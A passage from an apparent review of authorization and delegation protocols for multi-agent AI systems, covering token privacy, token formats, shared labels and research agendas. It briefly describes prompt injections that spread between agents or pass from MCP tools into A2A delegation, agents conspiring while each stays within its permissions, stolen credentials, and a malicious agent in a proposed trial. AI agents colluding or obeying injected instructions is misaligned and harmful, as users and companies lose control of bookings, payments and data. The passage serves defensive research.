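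Loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. CAPMAS tokens carry the user's request and some of the agents' reasoning in plain text, so the parking agent might learn where the user is flying and why. VERA has to disclose part of the delegation network to whoever checks it, and this can reveal which companies work together. A central gateway avoids some of this disclosure between companies, but its operator can see everything.

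Companies would also need compatible tokens. AIP uses one format for a single step and another for longer chains, CAPMAS uses macaroons, and Donno and colleagues use an A2A extension with their own additions. *InterSAGE* (2026) aims to simplify checking by comparing sets of permissions, so a receiving agent doesn't have to run the policy rules that AIP puts in its tokens for longer chains.

Even with a common format, companies would have to agree on what the labels mean. One company might allow "confidential" data to be shared with its suppliers, while another might forbid it. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, recount how a similar problem held back the Semantic Web, an earlier attempt to make web pages readable by software. Large groups struggled to agree on shared vocabularies, and labelling the data cost too much.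 Data labels for agents could fail for the same reasons.

Combining the two arrangements is probably the most practical option. Each company could run its own gateway and use short-lived signed tokens with other companies, starting with payments. A payment grant needs little more than a payer, a payee, an amount and an expiry, which companies already know how to describe.

### What the research agendas ask for

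The research agendas disagree about what matters most. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, look for gaps in existing security guidance. They used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, had an expert review them, and organised the risks into 193 main items in nine categories. They scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover each item.

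The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism (agents behaving differently from one run to the next), averaging 1.23, and on data leakage, averaging 1.34. The researchers consider 2 the minimum acceptable average. They report that no framework covers most of any category, but also that the best one, from the security organisation OWASP, covers 65.3% overall. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the percentage includes partial credit for weak coverage. The scores are more useful for finding neglected topics than for choosing a framework, because they measure what the guidance discusses, not whether it prevents attacks.

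Petrova and colleagues argue that progress now depends less on protocol design than on what standards bodies, regulators and payment networks build around the protocols. That fits the problems of revocation and shared labels, which no company can solve alone, but it fits the €9,000 claim less well because that attack exploited a technical choice about keys.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, focuses on threats that arise when agents interact. Lotfi and colleagues cite its examples of stolen credentials, coordinated manipulation and prompt injections that spread between agents. Narrowing what each token allows helps least against coordinated manipulation, since two agents can conspire while each stays within its own permissions. Prakash explicitly excludes that case from AIP's protection. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives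 more attention to delegation and lists revoking tokens that services check offline as an open problem.

The most specific calls for tests come from the people who built or analysed the protocols. Lotfi and colleagues want a large A2A simulator in which researchers can reproduce attacks, send malformed message sequences and test fixes. They also want studies of A2A and MCP together, including how a prompt injection from an MCP tool affects what an agent delegates over A2A. Prakash calls for trials of AIP in real workflows between organisations and a direct comparison with OAuth 2.1, the login standard MCP already uses.

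A trial across organisations could also measure revocation directly. Researchers could make one agent malicious halfway through a task, revoke its authority, and record how long the last affected agent kept working after that, how many honest agents lost access by mistake, and which bookings or payments still went through.
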